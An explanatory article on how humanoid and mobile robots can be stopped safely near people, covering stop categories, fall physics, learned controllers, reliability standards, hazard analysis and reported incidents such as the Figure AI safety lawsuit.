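# Stopping Humanoid and Mobile Robots Safely: Emergency Stops, Human Override and Trust in Factories and Homes

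## Why a walking robot cannot simply be switched off

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with a torso, two arms, and either legs or a wheeled base. A mobile robot is any robot that moves itself from place to place. Both increasingly work near people and need a way to stop before they hurt someone. On most machinery, someone presses a red button, the motors lose power, and the machine stops. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone nearby, because the motors that move its legs also hold it up.

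### How factory robots stop

Engineers distinguish robot stops by what causes them. A normal stop ends a task or shift when nothing has gone wrong. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a person comes too close. A person deliberately triggers an emergency stop to avert or reduce harm, and it overrides every other command. According to ABB's manual for its IRB 2600 industrial arm, an emergency stop also removes drive power and stays in force until someone resets it by hand.

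The signal for a protective stop usually comes from a sensor. ABB's controller manual, under the heading *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes dedicated inputs for signals from presence-sensing devices, typically laser scanners and light curtains (rows of beams across an opening). According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's arms can resume work automatically after a protective stop, whereas the red emergency stop button is only for emergencies, not daily routine. A busy robot might make dozens of protective stops in a shift and go for months without an emergency stop. A stopping method that damages the robot may therefore be tolerable for emergency stops, but it is useless for protective stops.

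IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power, whatever the reason for the stop. The last column of the table below shows how each applies to a two-legged robot.

| Stop category | Motor power | Fixed arm | Robot walking on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes clamp the joints; the arm may leave its planned path | Falls, unless its posture already stands unaided |
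| 1 | Kept until the robot is still, then cut | Follows its path to a halt, then the brakes hold it | Can end well if it first reaches a posture that needs no power |
| 2 | Kept throughout | Holds its position under power | Stays up for as long as its balance control works |

Manufacturers differ in which stop category they assign to each reason for stopping. On Universal Robots' arms, the emergency stop is Category 1 and the protective stop is Category 2, while an exceeded safety limit or an internal fault triggers a Category 1 or 0 stop. The emergency stop on ABB's arm defaults to Category 0. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the words "emergency stop" on a data sheet whether the power is cut immediately.

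A fixed arm reaches the same safe state whether it is stopped deliberately or loses power. Its base is bolted to the floor, and each joint typically has a brake that a spring presses shut and electricity holds open, so a loss of power closes it. In a Category 0 stop, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes it, every joint brakes as fast as it can. The arm is then rigid, its weight passes through the base into the floor, and no sensor, computer or program has to work for it to stay there. This helps designers, who cannot foresee every fault but can make all of them lead to the same safe stop.

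Cutting the power can be dangerous even with a robot arm. The arm can pin somebody against a table when its brakes close, and a gripper that needs power may drop what it holds. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, cites existing guidance that a loss of power should not lead to a loss of load. Engineers know how to build grippers that meet this requirement.

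### Balance that needs power

An object at rest stays upright when its centre of mass lies above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A four-wheeled cart has a wide support polygon and usually a low centre of mass, and cutting the power changes neither. The wheels lock, and the cart slides a little before stopping upright. It can still tip if it carries a heavy load too far to one side, but designers can calculate that limit in advance and keep the cart within it.

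A robot on two legs has a high centre of mass and a small support polygon (one foot, for much of each stride), and while it walks its centre of mass is often outside the polygon. Its computer keeps it upright by measuring its lean many times a second and correcting it with the ankles, the hips or another step. This is called actively controlled stability, meaning balance that needs continuous powered control, so the robot may fall when power is lost. Some wheeled machines also rely on it, such as those that balance on two wheels.

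Having the power off and the joints braked is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but Prather and Keller point out that it is not necessarily safe for a humanoid, and that a designer must assume a locked pose to be unstable. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the walking warehouse robot Digit, made a related point at a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025). Wise said that wheeled warehouse robots had already solved much of the safety problem by keeping their distance from everything. A humanoid, however, has to balance, and its value lies in touching things.

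In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a Category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems. The article gives no injury figures, but the mechanics are simple enough to check by hand.

### A fall in numbers

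Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall, with a mass of 66 kg and its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, is walking at 1 m/s. Its height and mass are close to the averages of 1.63 m and 66 kg that Prather and Keller give, drawing on a database of more than 160 humanoid models.

Its potential energy, mass times gravity times height, is 66 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 580 J. Its energy of motion is ½ × 66 × 1², or 33 J. The robot's height thus stores nearly eighteen times as much energy as its walking does. A wheeled cart of the same mass and speed has only the 33 J to lose, and its brakes turn that into heat. (A fallen robot's centre of mass rests perhaps 10 cm above the floor, so the fall releases nearer 520 J than 580.)

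Suppose every joint locks in mid-stride, with the centre of mass directly above the supporting foot and the toe 0.15 m ahead of it. To topple forward, the rigid robot must pivot over that toe, which raises its centre of mass by about 12 mm and takes about 8 J. The robot has 33 J of kinetic energy, so it falls.

A walking robot needs to take another step to stay upright, and a simple model shows how quickly it falls otherwise. The model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, a mass on top of a light leg, with the mass at a constant height *h*. When the mass is a horizontal distance *x* from the foot, gravity accelerates it further away at (*g*/*h*)*x*, so the acceleration increases as the robot leans further. For a height of 0.9 m, the time constant of this growth is √(*h*/*g*) = √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.30 s. Once the fall is under way, the lean multiplies by about 2.7 every 0.30 s.

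If the robot puts a foot down ahead of its mass, the same effect slows it as it approaches the point above the foot. It arrives there with no speed left if ½*v*² = ½(*g*/*h*)*d*², where *v* is the walking speed and *d* is the distance to the new foothold. So *d* = *v*√(*h*/*g*), which is about 0.30 m at 1 m/s. Roboticists call this place the capture point. If the foot lands short of it, the robot rolls over the foot and keeps going. If the foot lands beyond it, the robot stops before it is above the foot and tips back.

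A robot whose foot reaches 0.15 m ahead of the ankle can stop from about 0.5 m/s without taking a step, so the example robot, moving at 1 m/s, must step promptly. If the new foot lands 0.2 s after the stop command, the capture point has moved to nearly 0.6 m ahead of the old foothold. Even a short delay may therefore turn an easy stop into one that needs a long stride or several.

If the robot loses power, it cannot take a step to catch itself. A rigid robot that starts from rest with a lean of 5 degrees reaches 10 degrees after about 0.4 s, 30 degrees after about 0.75 s, and the floor after about 1.1 s. For most of that time it does not look much like it is falling, and a bystander who notices at 30 degrees has about a third of a second before it lands. The top of a uniform rod of the robot's height, toppling in the same way, hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The robot can strike anything within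 1.7 m of its feet, or farther if an arm is outstretched.

These estimates treat the robot as a stick figure. In a real collapse, friction in the gears of unpowered joints would slow the fall, and knees that fold freely would speed it up (free fall from 0.9 m takes 0.43 s). But no plausible correction would lengthen the fall from one second to ten, and a person cannot be expected to step in and catch the robot.

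### Learned controllers

Until recently, engineers wrote out a robot's movements as instructions, such as "go to this position", "close the gripper" or "wait for the conveyor". Many newer robots use a learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data or in simulation to choose the robot's movements or tasks. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns camera images, joint angles and balance readings into motor commands many times a second.

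Training sets the network's values. In one method, a simulated robot tries movements millions of times, and training strengthens those that score well, for example by keeping the robot upright. Another method adjusts the network until its output resembles recordings of people doing the task. Engineers don't write a rule such as "if the left foot slips, bend the right knee" in either method. The robot may still respond that way, but the response is spread over the network's values, so an engineer cannot look it up.

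Testing cannot cover every response either. A robot with 20 joints has 10²⁰ poses even if only ten positions are distinguished for each joint, and a computer that checked a million poses every second would need about three million years to check them all. The list would still leave out speed, floor, load, lighting and the people in the room. Prather and Keller reach the same conclusion about balance, finding that the range of situations a standard test would have to cover is at the limits of what is practicable. Because testing only samples the behaviour, a robot that responds well in two situations may still fail in one that lies between them, and nothing in the network marks where that will happen.

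Bivans calls such movements potentially "non-deterministic", although many trained networks return the same output whenever they receive exactly the same input. In a real building the input never repeats exactly, so the distinction matters little to a safety engineer, who in either case can no longer rely on the conventional assumption that a known event leads to a known response.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

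A safety function, such as stopping when a person is near, is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Two scales are used to grade how reliable it must be. Performance levels (PL), from the machinery standard ISO 13849, run from a to e, with e the strictest. Safety integrity levels (SIL), from IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it, are numbered, with higher numbers stricter. Both are based partly on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to do its job. Both also include requirements for design and for avoiding built-in mistakes.

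PL d and SIL 2 cover the same band, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one failure every one million to ten million hours of operation. A single robot running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours. For a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year, the band allows between one failure every five years and two failures a year. A broken stop does harm only if somebody needs it before the fault is found.

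Prather and Keller give PL d or SIL 2 as the usual requirement for the most critical safety functions of industrial robots. Universal Robots certifies its arms to PL d with a "Category 3" design, in which two independent channels check each other so that no single fault disables the function. (This category describes the wiring and has nothing to do with the stop categories 0, 1 and 2.)

A PL d stop nearly guarantees that a fixed arm will stand still safely, but on a walking robot it may guarantee only that the power will go off. Whether the robot then stays up depends on its stride, its load and the floor, and it can fall even when all its hardware works perfectly. Prather and Keller therefore argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, and that a success rate across actual situations would describe it better. Carmakers already make a similar distinction for automated driving,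 where a car with no broken parts can still misjudge a road. When Prather and Keller wrote, ISO 25785-1, a dedicated safety standard for industrial robots with actively controlled stability, was still in development.

### Where these robots work in late 2026

Humanoid robots are still far fewer than conventional industrial robots. More than five million industrial robots work in factories worldwide, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). The market researcher Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, with most of the recent growth in parks, shops and other public venues, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

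Only a minority of humanoid robots go to industry. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of the year and warehousing at 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, and entertainment, research and the collection of training data for more than 60%. Many of the robots in that last group are small models, lighter than the example robot, and the count also seems to include humanoids on wheels, so the number of full-sized walking robots must be well below the total.

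The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, Robotics & Automation News reported in November in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A warehouse operator has trained staff and can put up barriers or close an aisle.

Homes have none of this, and humanoids there are still in trials and first sales. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described startups beginning home tests in August 2026 and said experts expected wider adoption to take years. By October, a San Francisco company was offering house cleaning by humanoid (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). The company 1X planned to place its NEO robot in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy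 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes that remote operators would at first partly control the robot.

The developer Figure gave its learned controller a harder test in 30 homes that were new to it. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, which included folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a version that lacked one set of training data. The figures show how much a controller's behaviour in an unfamiliar room can depend on its training data, although they do not measure safety.

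Some home robots avoid the balance problem by rolling instead of walking. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes GigaAI's SeeLight S1 rolling from counter to counter. The first 100 of these robots had entered household testing in China by June 2026. A legged robot may fall near a toddler on the floor or an elderly person who cannot move away in a second. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid of more than 60 kg could trap either of them, or a pet, underneath.

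## Listing the ways the robot can fail

The right way to stop a robot depends on what has gone wrong. Cutting the power suits a robot that is flailing while it hangs from a hoist, but not one that has just stumbled beside a child. Designers therefore list the hazards before choosing the stop.

Under ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, the designer first sets the machine's limits (who will use it, where and for what), then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, and judges whether the risk needs reducing. The same steps apply to much simpler products, such as Elegoo's Mars Pro 3D printer, whose test report goes through them clause by clause. A draft revision from ISO (2025) keeps the process iterative, so a designer who adds a safety measure assesses the machine again with the measure in place. This reassessment is essential for a walking robot, because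 the added measure may be a stop that makes it fall.

### From limits to risks

Setting the limits includes stating how the robot stays upright. Prather and Keller offer a scale for this. A Level 1 robot stays upright when someone switches it off, a Level 2 robot has to balance, a Level 3 robot can also step to catch itself, and a Level 4 robot can hold on to things such as handrails. The example robot is at Level 3 wherever it works, but its other limits change when it moves from a warehouse to a home, even if the machine stays the same. A warehouse operator can restrict access to trained adults and keep the floor flat and dry. A manufacturer can put the same conditions in a manual for households, but a toddler will not know to follow them.

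Engineers usually use two methods to look for hazards. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they suppose that each part fails in turn and trace the consequences, which is a good way to find forgotten parts. In a fault tree, they start from the harm, such as "robot lands on a person", and work back to every combination of events that could cause it. This method is better at finding combinations, such as a weak battery that can power ordinary walking but not the sudden effort of a recovery step.

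The risk of each hazard depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often the event happens, how often somebody is within reach, and whether that person can get away. Suppose the example robot falls once every 1,000 hours of operation (an invented figure). If someone is within reach 2% of the time in a warehouse, the robot falls near a person once every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 2,000 hours a year each would have four such falls a year. If someone is within reach 20% of the time at home, the robot falls near a person once every 5,000 hours, and 1,000 household robots working two hours a day each would have about 146 such falls a year. People at home are also less able to get away.

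Prather and Keller's ranking of risks for different uses seems to understate the physical danger of robots in homes. They put physical safety first for warehouses and for the care of elderly people. For general home assistants, their top risks are privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance on the robot, and its limited abilities in cluttered rooms. Those are real problems, but their own warning that a falling robot could trap a toddler or a pet applies to any walking robot in a home, whatever its job.

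### The main failures

The table below lists the main failures for the example robot. The time available runs from the first sign the robot could detect until it hits a person or the floor. The times are estimates for comparing failures and are too rough to use as design values.

| Failure | Warning sign | Time available | Exposed in a factory | Exposed in a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of balance | The lean grows despite corrections, or the next foothold is out of reach | About 1 s, with a recovery step needed in the first few tenths | Workers within 1.7 m, for example at a handover point | Toddlers on the floor, pets, people who cannot step away |
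| Battery running down | Falling charge and voltage | Minutes | Few people, if the robot can reach a marked parking area | Anyone in the room, or below the robot on stairs |
| Sudden loss of power | Usually none | 0.4 to 1.1 s | Workers nearby, technicians changing a battery | Anyone nearby, with no trained person to help |
| Lost link to a remote operator or fleet computer | Expected messages stop arriving | The distance to the nearest person divided by the robot's speed | Workers in the robot's path | Residents who rely on the operator to see them |
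| Sensor fault | Two sensors disagree, or a reading freezes | Under 1 s for a balance sensor, often longer for a camera | People crossing an aisle | Children and pets low in the camera's view |
| Actuator (joint motor) fault | A joint's position or current does not match the command | Tenths of a second | Workers passing parts to the robot, technicians | People taking an object from the robot |
| Learned controller in a situation unlike its training | Often none, though the inputs may look unusual | From under 1 s to minutes | People near an odd load or a spill | Anyone, since every home is different |
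| Wrong or misunderstood command | No hardware alarm, but the planned action does not fit the scene | Seconds, if the robot checks before it moves | Workers who expect a different movement | Children who give commands, people the robot mishears |

Predicting a loss of balance can leave more time to respond. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, includes an algorithm that predicted a loss of stability more than 1 s ahead from patterns in the robot's measurements. The example robot's fall lasts about 1.1 s, so a warning that early would roughly double the time available. However, an algorithm tuned to warn early will also raise the alarm for some stumbles from which the robot would have recovered, and each false alarm interrupts the work.

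Running out of charge should be among the easiest failures to handle. If the robot draws 500 W on average from a 1 kWh battery, the last 5% lasts six minutes, which is plenty of time to walk to a clear spot and sit down. A broken connector or a blown fuse can cut power without warning. Designers should list these failures separately from a low battery, because a low-battery alarm won't catch them.

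Lost communication also covers two different failures. If the robot loses its link to a remote operator, its own computer can still keep it upright, but it may carry on with nobody watching. A robot that waits half a second before treating the link as lost travels half a metre at 1 m/s before it begins to stop. Losing the link between the robot's computer and its joints is far more urgent. With a time constant of 0.30 s, an uncorrected lean grows by about 40% during a gap of a tenth of a second.

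A sensor that gives wrong readings can be worse than one that stops working, because the robot keeps acting on them. Suppose the tilt sensor drifts by 5 degrees. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m up, the computer's estimate of its horizontal position will be off by 0.9 × sin 5°, or about 8 cm. That is more than half of the 15 cm between the ankle and the toe, and the robot may tip itself over while correcting a lean that does not exist.

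An actuator fault can make a robot's hands and feet dangerous, as well as its weight. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* describes research in which the failure of one joint's motor made robot arms move chaotically. It also describes a detection method that classified physical contacts in under 20 ms with 99.6% accuracy. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 4 cm in 20 ms, so even quick detection comes too late to prevent the initial blow, but it can shorten the push that follows or keep the hand from pinning someone.

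A robot with a learned controller may do the wrong thing even when every sensor and motor passes its checks. For example, a robot whose network was trained on rigid boxes may lift a half-full water container and then lose its balance as the water moves. No component reports an error because none has failed in the ordinary sense. The first measurable sign may be the robot's lean, and by then the failure belongs in the first row of the table.

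A wrong command can come from a person, from another computer, or from an intruder who has breached the robot's security. A warehouse system might send the robot to aisle 14, where someone is standing on a ladder, instead of aisle 41. At home, a person might say "put that down" without making clear what "that" is. Prather and Keller add that a lifelike form leads people to expect the robot to understand more than it does, which makes them less likely to spell out what they want.

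### When every part works and someone is still hurt

A fault is a departure from what the designers specified, such as a seized motor or a program that crashes. A robot can also injure someone while working exactly as specified, because the designers did not account for a person being there. Spare sensors and more reliable electronics reduce the harm from faults, but they do not help when the specified movement is itself dangerous.

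*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes an incident, reported in June 2026, at a martial arts show in an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region. A boy of kindergarten age leaned in close to a performing Unitree G1 humanoid, and its spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but was reportedly not seriously injured. Robots at such shows perform programmed routines, and Lim notes that they are still poor at recognising sudden changes around them.

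According to the subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers believe the robot was functioning "as intended". The article neither names nor quotes any engineer, so this is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the kick was part of the act. If it is true, a search for a broken part would find nothing, and even a rate of zero dangerous failures per hour would not have prevented the kick.

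Press reports do not establish how hard the robot kicked. Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg. Prada, citing the technology site Futurism, gives more than 100 newton-metres, which is the turning force of a joint rather than the force of a kick. The force of a blow depends mostly on how fast the foot is moving and how quickly it stops. If the foot and shin act like a 3 kg mass moving at 5 m/s and stop within 5 cm, the average force is ½ × 3 × 5² ÷ 0.05, or 750 newtons.

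Neither account mentions an attempt to stop the robot, and one would probably have come too late. A spinning kick is over in about a second, and an operator needs much of that time to notice the child and press a button. Cutting the power mid-kick would also have left a 32 kg robot on one leg beside him. A fence would have protected him, as would a rule that the robot does not start a kick while anyone is within reach.

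Lim reports an earlier injury of this kind in March, when a G1 swung its arm during a dance routine and injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province. To find such hazards in advance, a designer can go through the robot's normal movements and consider what each would do to a person or pet in the way. In a warehouse, the robot might turn round while holding a crate at head height. In a home, it might sit down on a cat or shut a drawer on a child's fingers.

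### Other incidents on video

In a widely shared video from May 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hung from a stand and suddenly thrashed its arms and legs with two people close by. The footage does not show the cause or whether anyone tried to stop the robot. One plausible explanation is that a balance program was running while the feet were off the ground. Its corrections would have had no effect on the robot's lean, so it would have made larger ones. Williams (2026), in *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, blames a lost remote connection for the thrashing in a similar clip, but does not give the robot's model, the date or any evidence. Cutting the power would have been a reasonable response because the stand was already holding the H1 up.

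*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a humanoid robot's crash in Beijing in August 2026. The robot sprinted past the finish line of a track without slowing down, hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, with sparks bursting from its hip. Landymore places the crash at practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games, while Williams places it at the World Robot Conference, held in the city at about the same time. Several camera angles suggest that the video is real, although Futurism could not confirm it. Neither article mentions a stop command.

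It is therefore unclear whether the robot had a fault or too little room to stop. A robot running at 8 m/s that slows by 3 m/s every second needs about 11 m to stop. If the track had less room than that, a crash was likely even if every part was working. In another video from the event's training runs, Unitree's "Superman" robot also failed to slow in time and hit an electrical box. The two crashes suggest that the teams had worked harder on running than on stopping, or that the organisers had left too little space beyond the line.

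On 22 October 2026 another Unitree robot, the H2-X, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) includes no cause, company comment or mention of a stop. Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue, where people may well be nearby. A hard fall like this one can break off parts, which may travel farther than the robot can reach, and designers can easily overlook this hazard.

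### The Figure AI lawsuit

Videos show little about how a company handles hazards before the public sees a robot, but a lawsuit against the developer Figure AI contains detailed claims about this. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. The details below are one side's allegations.

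Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that Gruendel alleges he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or risk-assessment process in his first week. He says that in impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

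Gruendel says he pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots, and that Figure cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, also reports allegations that Figure dropped certification of the emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable stop controls. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports Gruendel's claim that Figure "gutted" a safety plan that had helped persuade investors, in the same month that the funding round closed.

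A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks earlier. Records of the raise and review, if genuine, bear more on why he was dismissed than on whether the robots were dangerous, for which the test records and the refrigerator door would be better evidence. In June 2025 Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", though in a post about its battery.

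Figure had not yet filed a response when Mike Kalil wrote about the case. How the case has progressed since November 2025 is unclear, and the allegations should be treated as untested. They do point to a company's own engineers as a group that a hazard list can easily miss. These engineers stand beside the robots long before any customer does, when the software changes often and the emergency stop may be unfinished.

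### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by operating hours, and there is no reliable public count of either for humanoids. Shipment figures do not help much, since a robot may work two shifts a day or sit unused. Company statements can also mislead. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was working for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until some time in March, a single robot had operated at the South Carolina factory, practising outside production hours.

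The count of failures is also unreliable. Crowds film robots at shows and races and share the most spectacular moments, but a fall in a closed warehouse or a private home may never become public. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no internal system for tracking near misses. Unitree's robots appear in most of the incidents above, but they also appear at a great many public events, so we can't conclude from the videos that they are more dangerous than other makes.

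Official-looking lists have a similar weakness. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Figure case as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). The entry rests on allegations in a lawsuit, so a tally that treated every entry as an injury would be wrong. Designers can add rows to their tables from published incidents, but they have to get the frequencies from their own logs of hours walked, falls, stops and near misses.

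## Choosing what the robot does when it is told to stop

Once designers have listed the ways a robot can fail, they have to choose how it should respond to each. The response should bring the robot to a minimum-risk condition, a posture or state in which the remaining risk is acceptable, such as standing still, kneeling or sitting. Unlike a fixed arm, a walking robot usually has to keep moving to reach that condition, so it needs a fallback controller, a separate control program that takes over when something triggers a stop.

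In Machine Design, Bivans recommends that a robot respond to a trigger by slowing down, changing route or pausing when that is enough, so that it seldom needs the harshest stops. When it does have to stop, designers have six main options.

### Six ways to stop

The table compares the options for the example robot. For options that involve a wheeled robot, it uses a wheeled machine of the same mass and speed. The times and energies are rough estimates that assume the robot draws 200 W while standing, 500 W while walking and up to 1 kW in a sudden effort.

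| What the robot does | Time | Energy from the battery | New hazard | Robots it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts power (Category 0) | Immediate, but a fall then lasts 0.4 to 1.1 s | None | A two-legged robot falls; a gripper may drop its load | Wheeled bases, and any robot already sitting or hanging |
| Brakes, then cuts power (Category 1) | About 0.5 s | Very little | Tips over if it brakes too hard | Wheeled bases with arms |
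| Freezes under power (Category 2) | Under 0.1 s | 200 W for as long as it holds | Falls if caught in mid-stride; keeps pinning anything it has trapped | Wheeled bases, four-legged robots with at least three feet down |
| Steps to a stable stance | About 1.1 s | 0.5 to 1 kJ, then 200 W | A foot, knee or arm hits someone | Two-legged and four-legged robots |
| Kneels or sits | 2 to 4 s more | Up to about 4 kJ, then none | Crushes whatever is underneath | Two-legged robots; four-legged robots can lie down |
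| Falls in a controlled way | 0.4 to 1.1 s | Up to about 1 kJ | Lands on someone within 1.7 m | Two-legged robots, as a last resort |

Cutting the power is the only option that needs no working battery, motor or computer. A four-legged robot can often tolerate this because its body drops only a few tens of centimetres, though the falling body could still trap a hand.

A wheeled base with arms can brake first, but it begins to tip if its deceleration exceeds *g* × *d*/*h*, where *d* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *d* is 0.25 m and *h* is 0.9 m, the limit is 2.7 m/s², and stopping from 1 m/s takes at least 0.37 s and 18 cm. Arms that hold a load out in front reduce *d*, so the base has to brake more gently.

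Freezing means holding every joint at its current angle, whereas a robot standing under balance control keeps making small corrections with its ankles and hips. Both are Category 2 stops. The example robot falls if it freezes in mid-stride at 1 m/s, however powerful its motors are.

Kneeling takes longer, but afterwards the robot can switch its motors off, and a later fall would release less energy. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass to 0.5 m, toppling releases about 260 J, half as much as toppling from standing.

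### Where a stop should end

A fallback controller needs a more precise target than "standing still". In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) defined the target for a Unitree G1 as an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default posture. They simulated stops at evenly spaced moments while the robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. About 28% of the stops ended in a fall or a collision.

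Most of those failures happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its legs were already still, but its arms hit something as they moved to their default posture, because the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings. A designer could avoid some of these collisions by stopping the legs first and leaving the arms where they are until there is a clear path. In another simulation, higher floor friction raised the share of unsafe stops from about 31% to 37%, because a robot that brakes hard can tip over the edge of its foot if the foot cannot slip.

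Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. A humanoid may have trouble complying, because it can hit someone when it recoils or swings an arm to stay upright. They suggest that a humanoid near people stand almost still with both feet down, in a pose from which it would fall away from them if the power then failed.

### A robot in mid-stride

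Suppose a protective stop triggers just as the example robot's centre of mass passes over its supporting foot. The next foot lands 0.2 s later, by which time the robot has sped up from 1 m/s to about 1.2 m/s. If that foot lands on the capture point, nearly 0.6 m ahead of the supporting foot, the robot will have almost stopped above it about 1.1 s after the stop command.

In an open aisle this is clearly the best choice. The robot can stay standing if it is expected to resume work in a few seconds. After an emergency stop, it can kneel and then cut its power, which makes the whole sequence a Category 1 stop.

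The step does not help someone standing 0.4 m in front of the robot. Freezing or cutting the power would not help either, because the robot would then fall towards them. The stop has to begin earlier when someone is that close.

### The same robot holding a heavy tote

When the robot holds a 15 kg tote with the tote's centre 0.4 m ahead of its ankles, it leans back to keep the combined centre of mass over the ankles. This puts the robot's own centre of mass 15 × 0.4 ÷ 66, or about 9 cm, behind them. If the gripper then opens, the tote no longer balances the robot. A heel that extends 6 cm behind the ankle is too short to hold the robot up, so it must step back quickly or fall over backwards. The tote also falls 1 m and lands with about 147 J of energy, perhaps on someone's foot.

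A gripper that stays closed without power keeps the robot from dropping the tote, as the guidance on loss of load requires. But if the robot falls, the tote falls with it, and the robot cannot use its arms to break the fall. Kneeling with the tote held out in front is also awkward, because the load pulls the robot forward as its knees bend.

If there is time, the robot should step into a stable stance, draw the tote in, set it down, let go and only then kneel, which might take eight seconds. But if someone's hand were caught under the tote, lowering it would crush the hand. An ordinary emergency stop signal doesn't include the reason someone pressed the button, so a cautious default is to stand still and hold the load until a person confirms that the robot may lower it.

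Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that interrupting a physical action halfway can create new risks. Industrial teams should therefore approve in advance how the robot may break off each action. For the tote, they would need separate plans for stopping during lifting, carrying and setting down.

### A home robot on stairs or beside a toddler

On stairs, the robot cannot put its foot wherever its balance requires. Suppose it is walking down at 0.4 m/s on treads 0.25 m deep. The capture point starts 0.12 m ahead of the supporting foot, but if the next foot takes 0.3 s to land, the point has moved to about 0.33 m, beyond the next tread. The robot may need two more steps before it can stand still. (The model assumes level ground, so the real problem is probably harder.)

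A fall on stairs would be much worse than on a flat floor. Ten steps of 0.18 m each add about 1,170 J (66 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1.8 m) to the 580 J the robot already has from standing upright. Kneeling is difficult because the tread is shallow. A better minimum-risk condition is to stand with both feet on one tread, holding the handrail if the robot can, or to sit back on the stairs behind it. Designers would have to develop and test either movement specifically for stairs.

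If the robot loses its balance there, it needs to know where the steps are. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to detect them with a depth camera on its head. They started from nine human movement sequences recorded on flat ground, then varied the terrain in simulation, including stairs, and sometimes cut the torque of random joints. In one demonstration, the robot is pushed towards stairs and reaches out with its arms to stop its fall.

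Movements that are sensible elsewhere become dangerous next to a toddler. If the child is sitting half a metre away, a recovery step could land on the child's leg, and kneeling could pin the child under the robot's shin. The robot should keep both feet in place and keep balancing until an adult has moved the child. Sitting down before the child comes near is better still. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) describes a plan to seat the robot in front of the child, which made a fall unlikely. Agility's Digit 5 also sits down near people.

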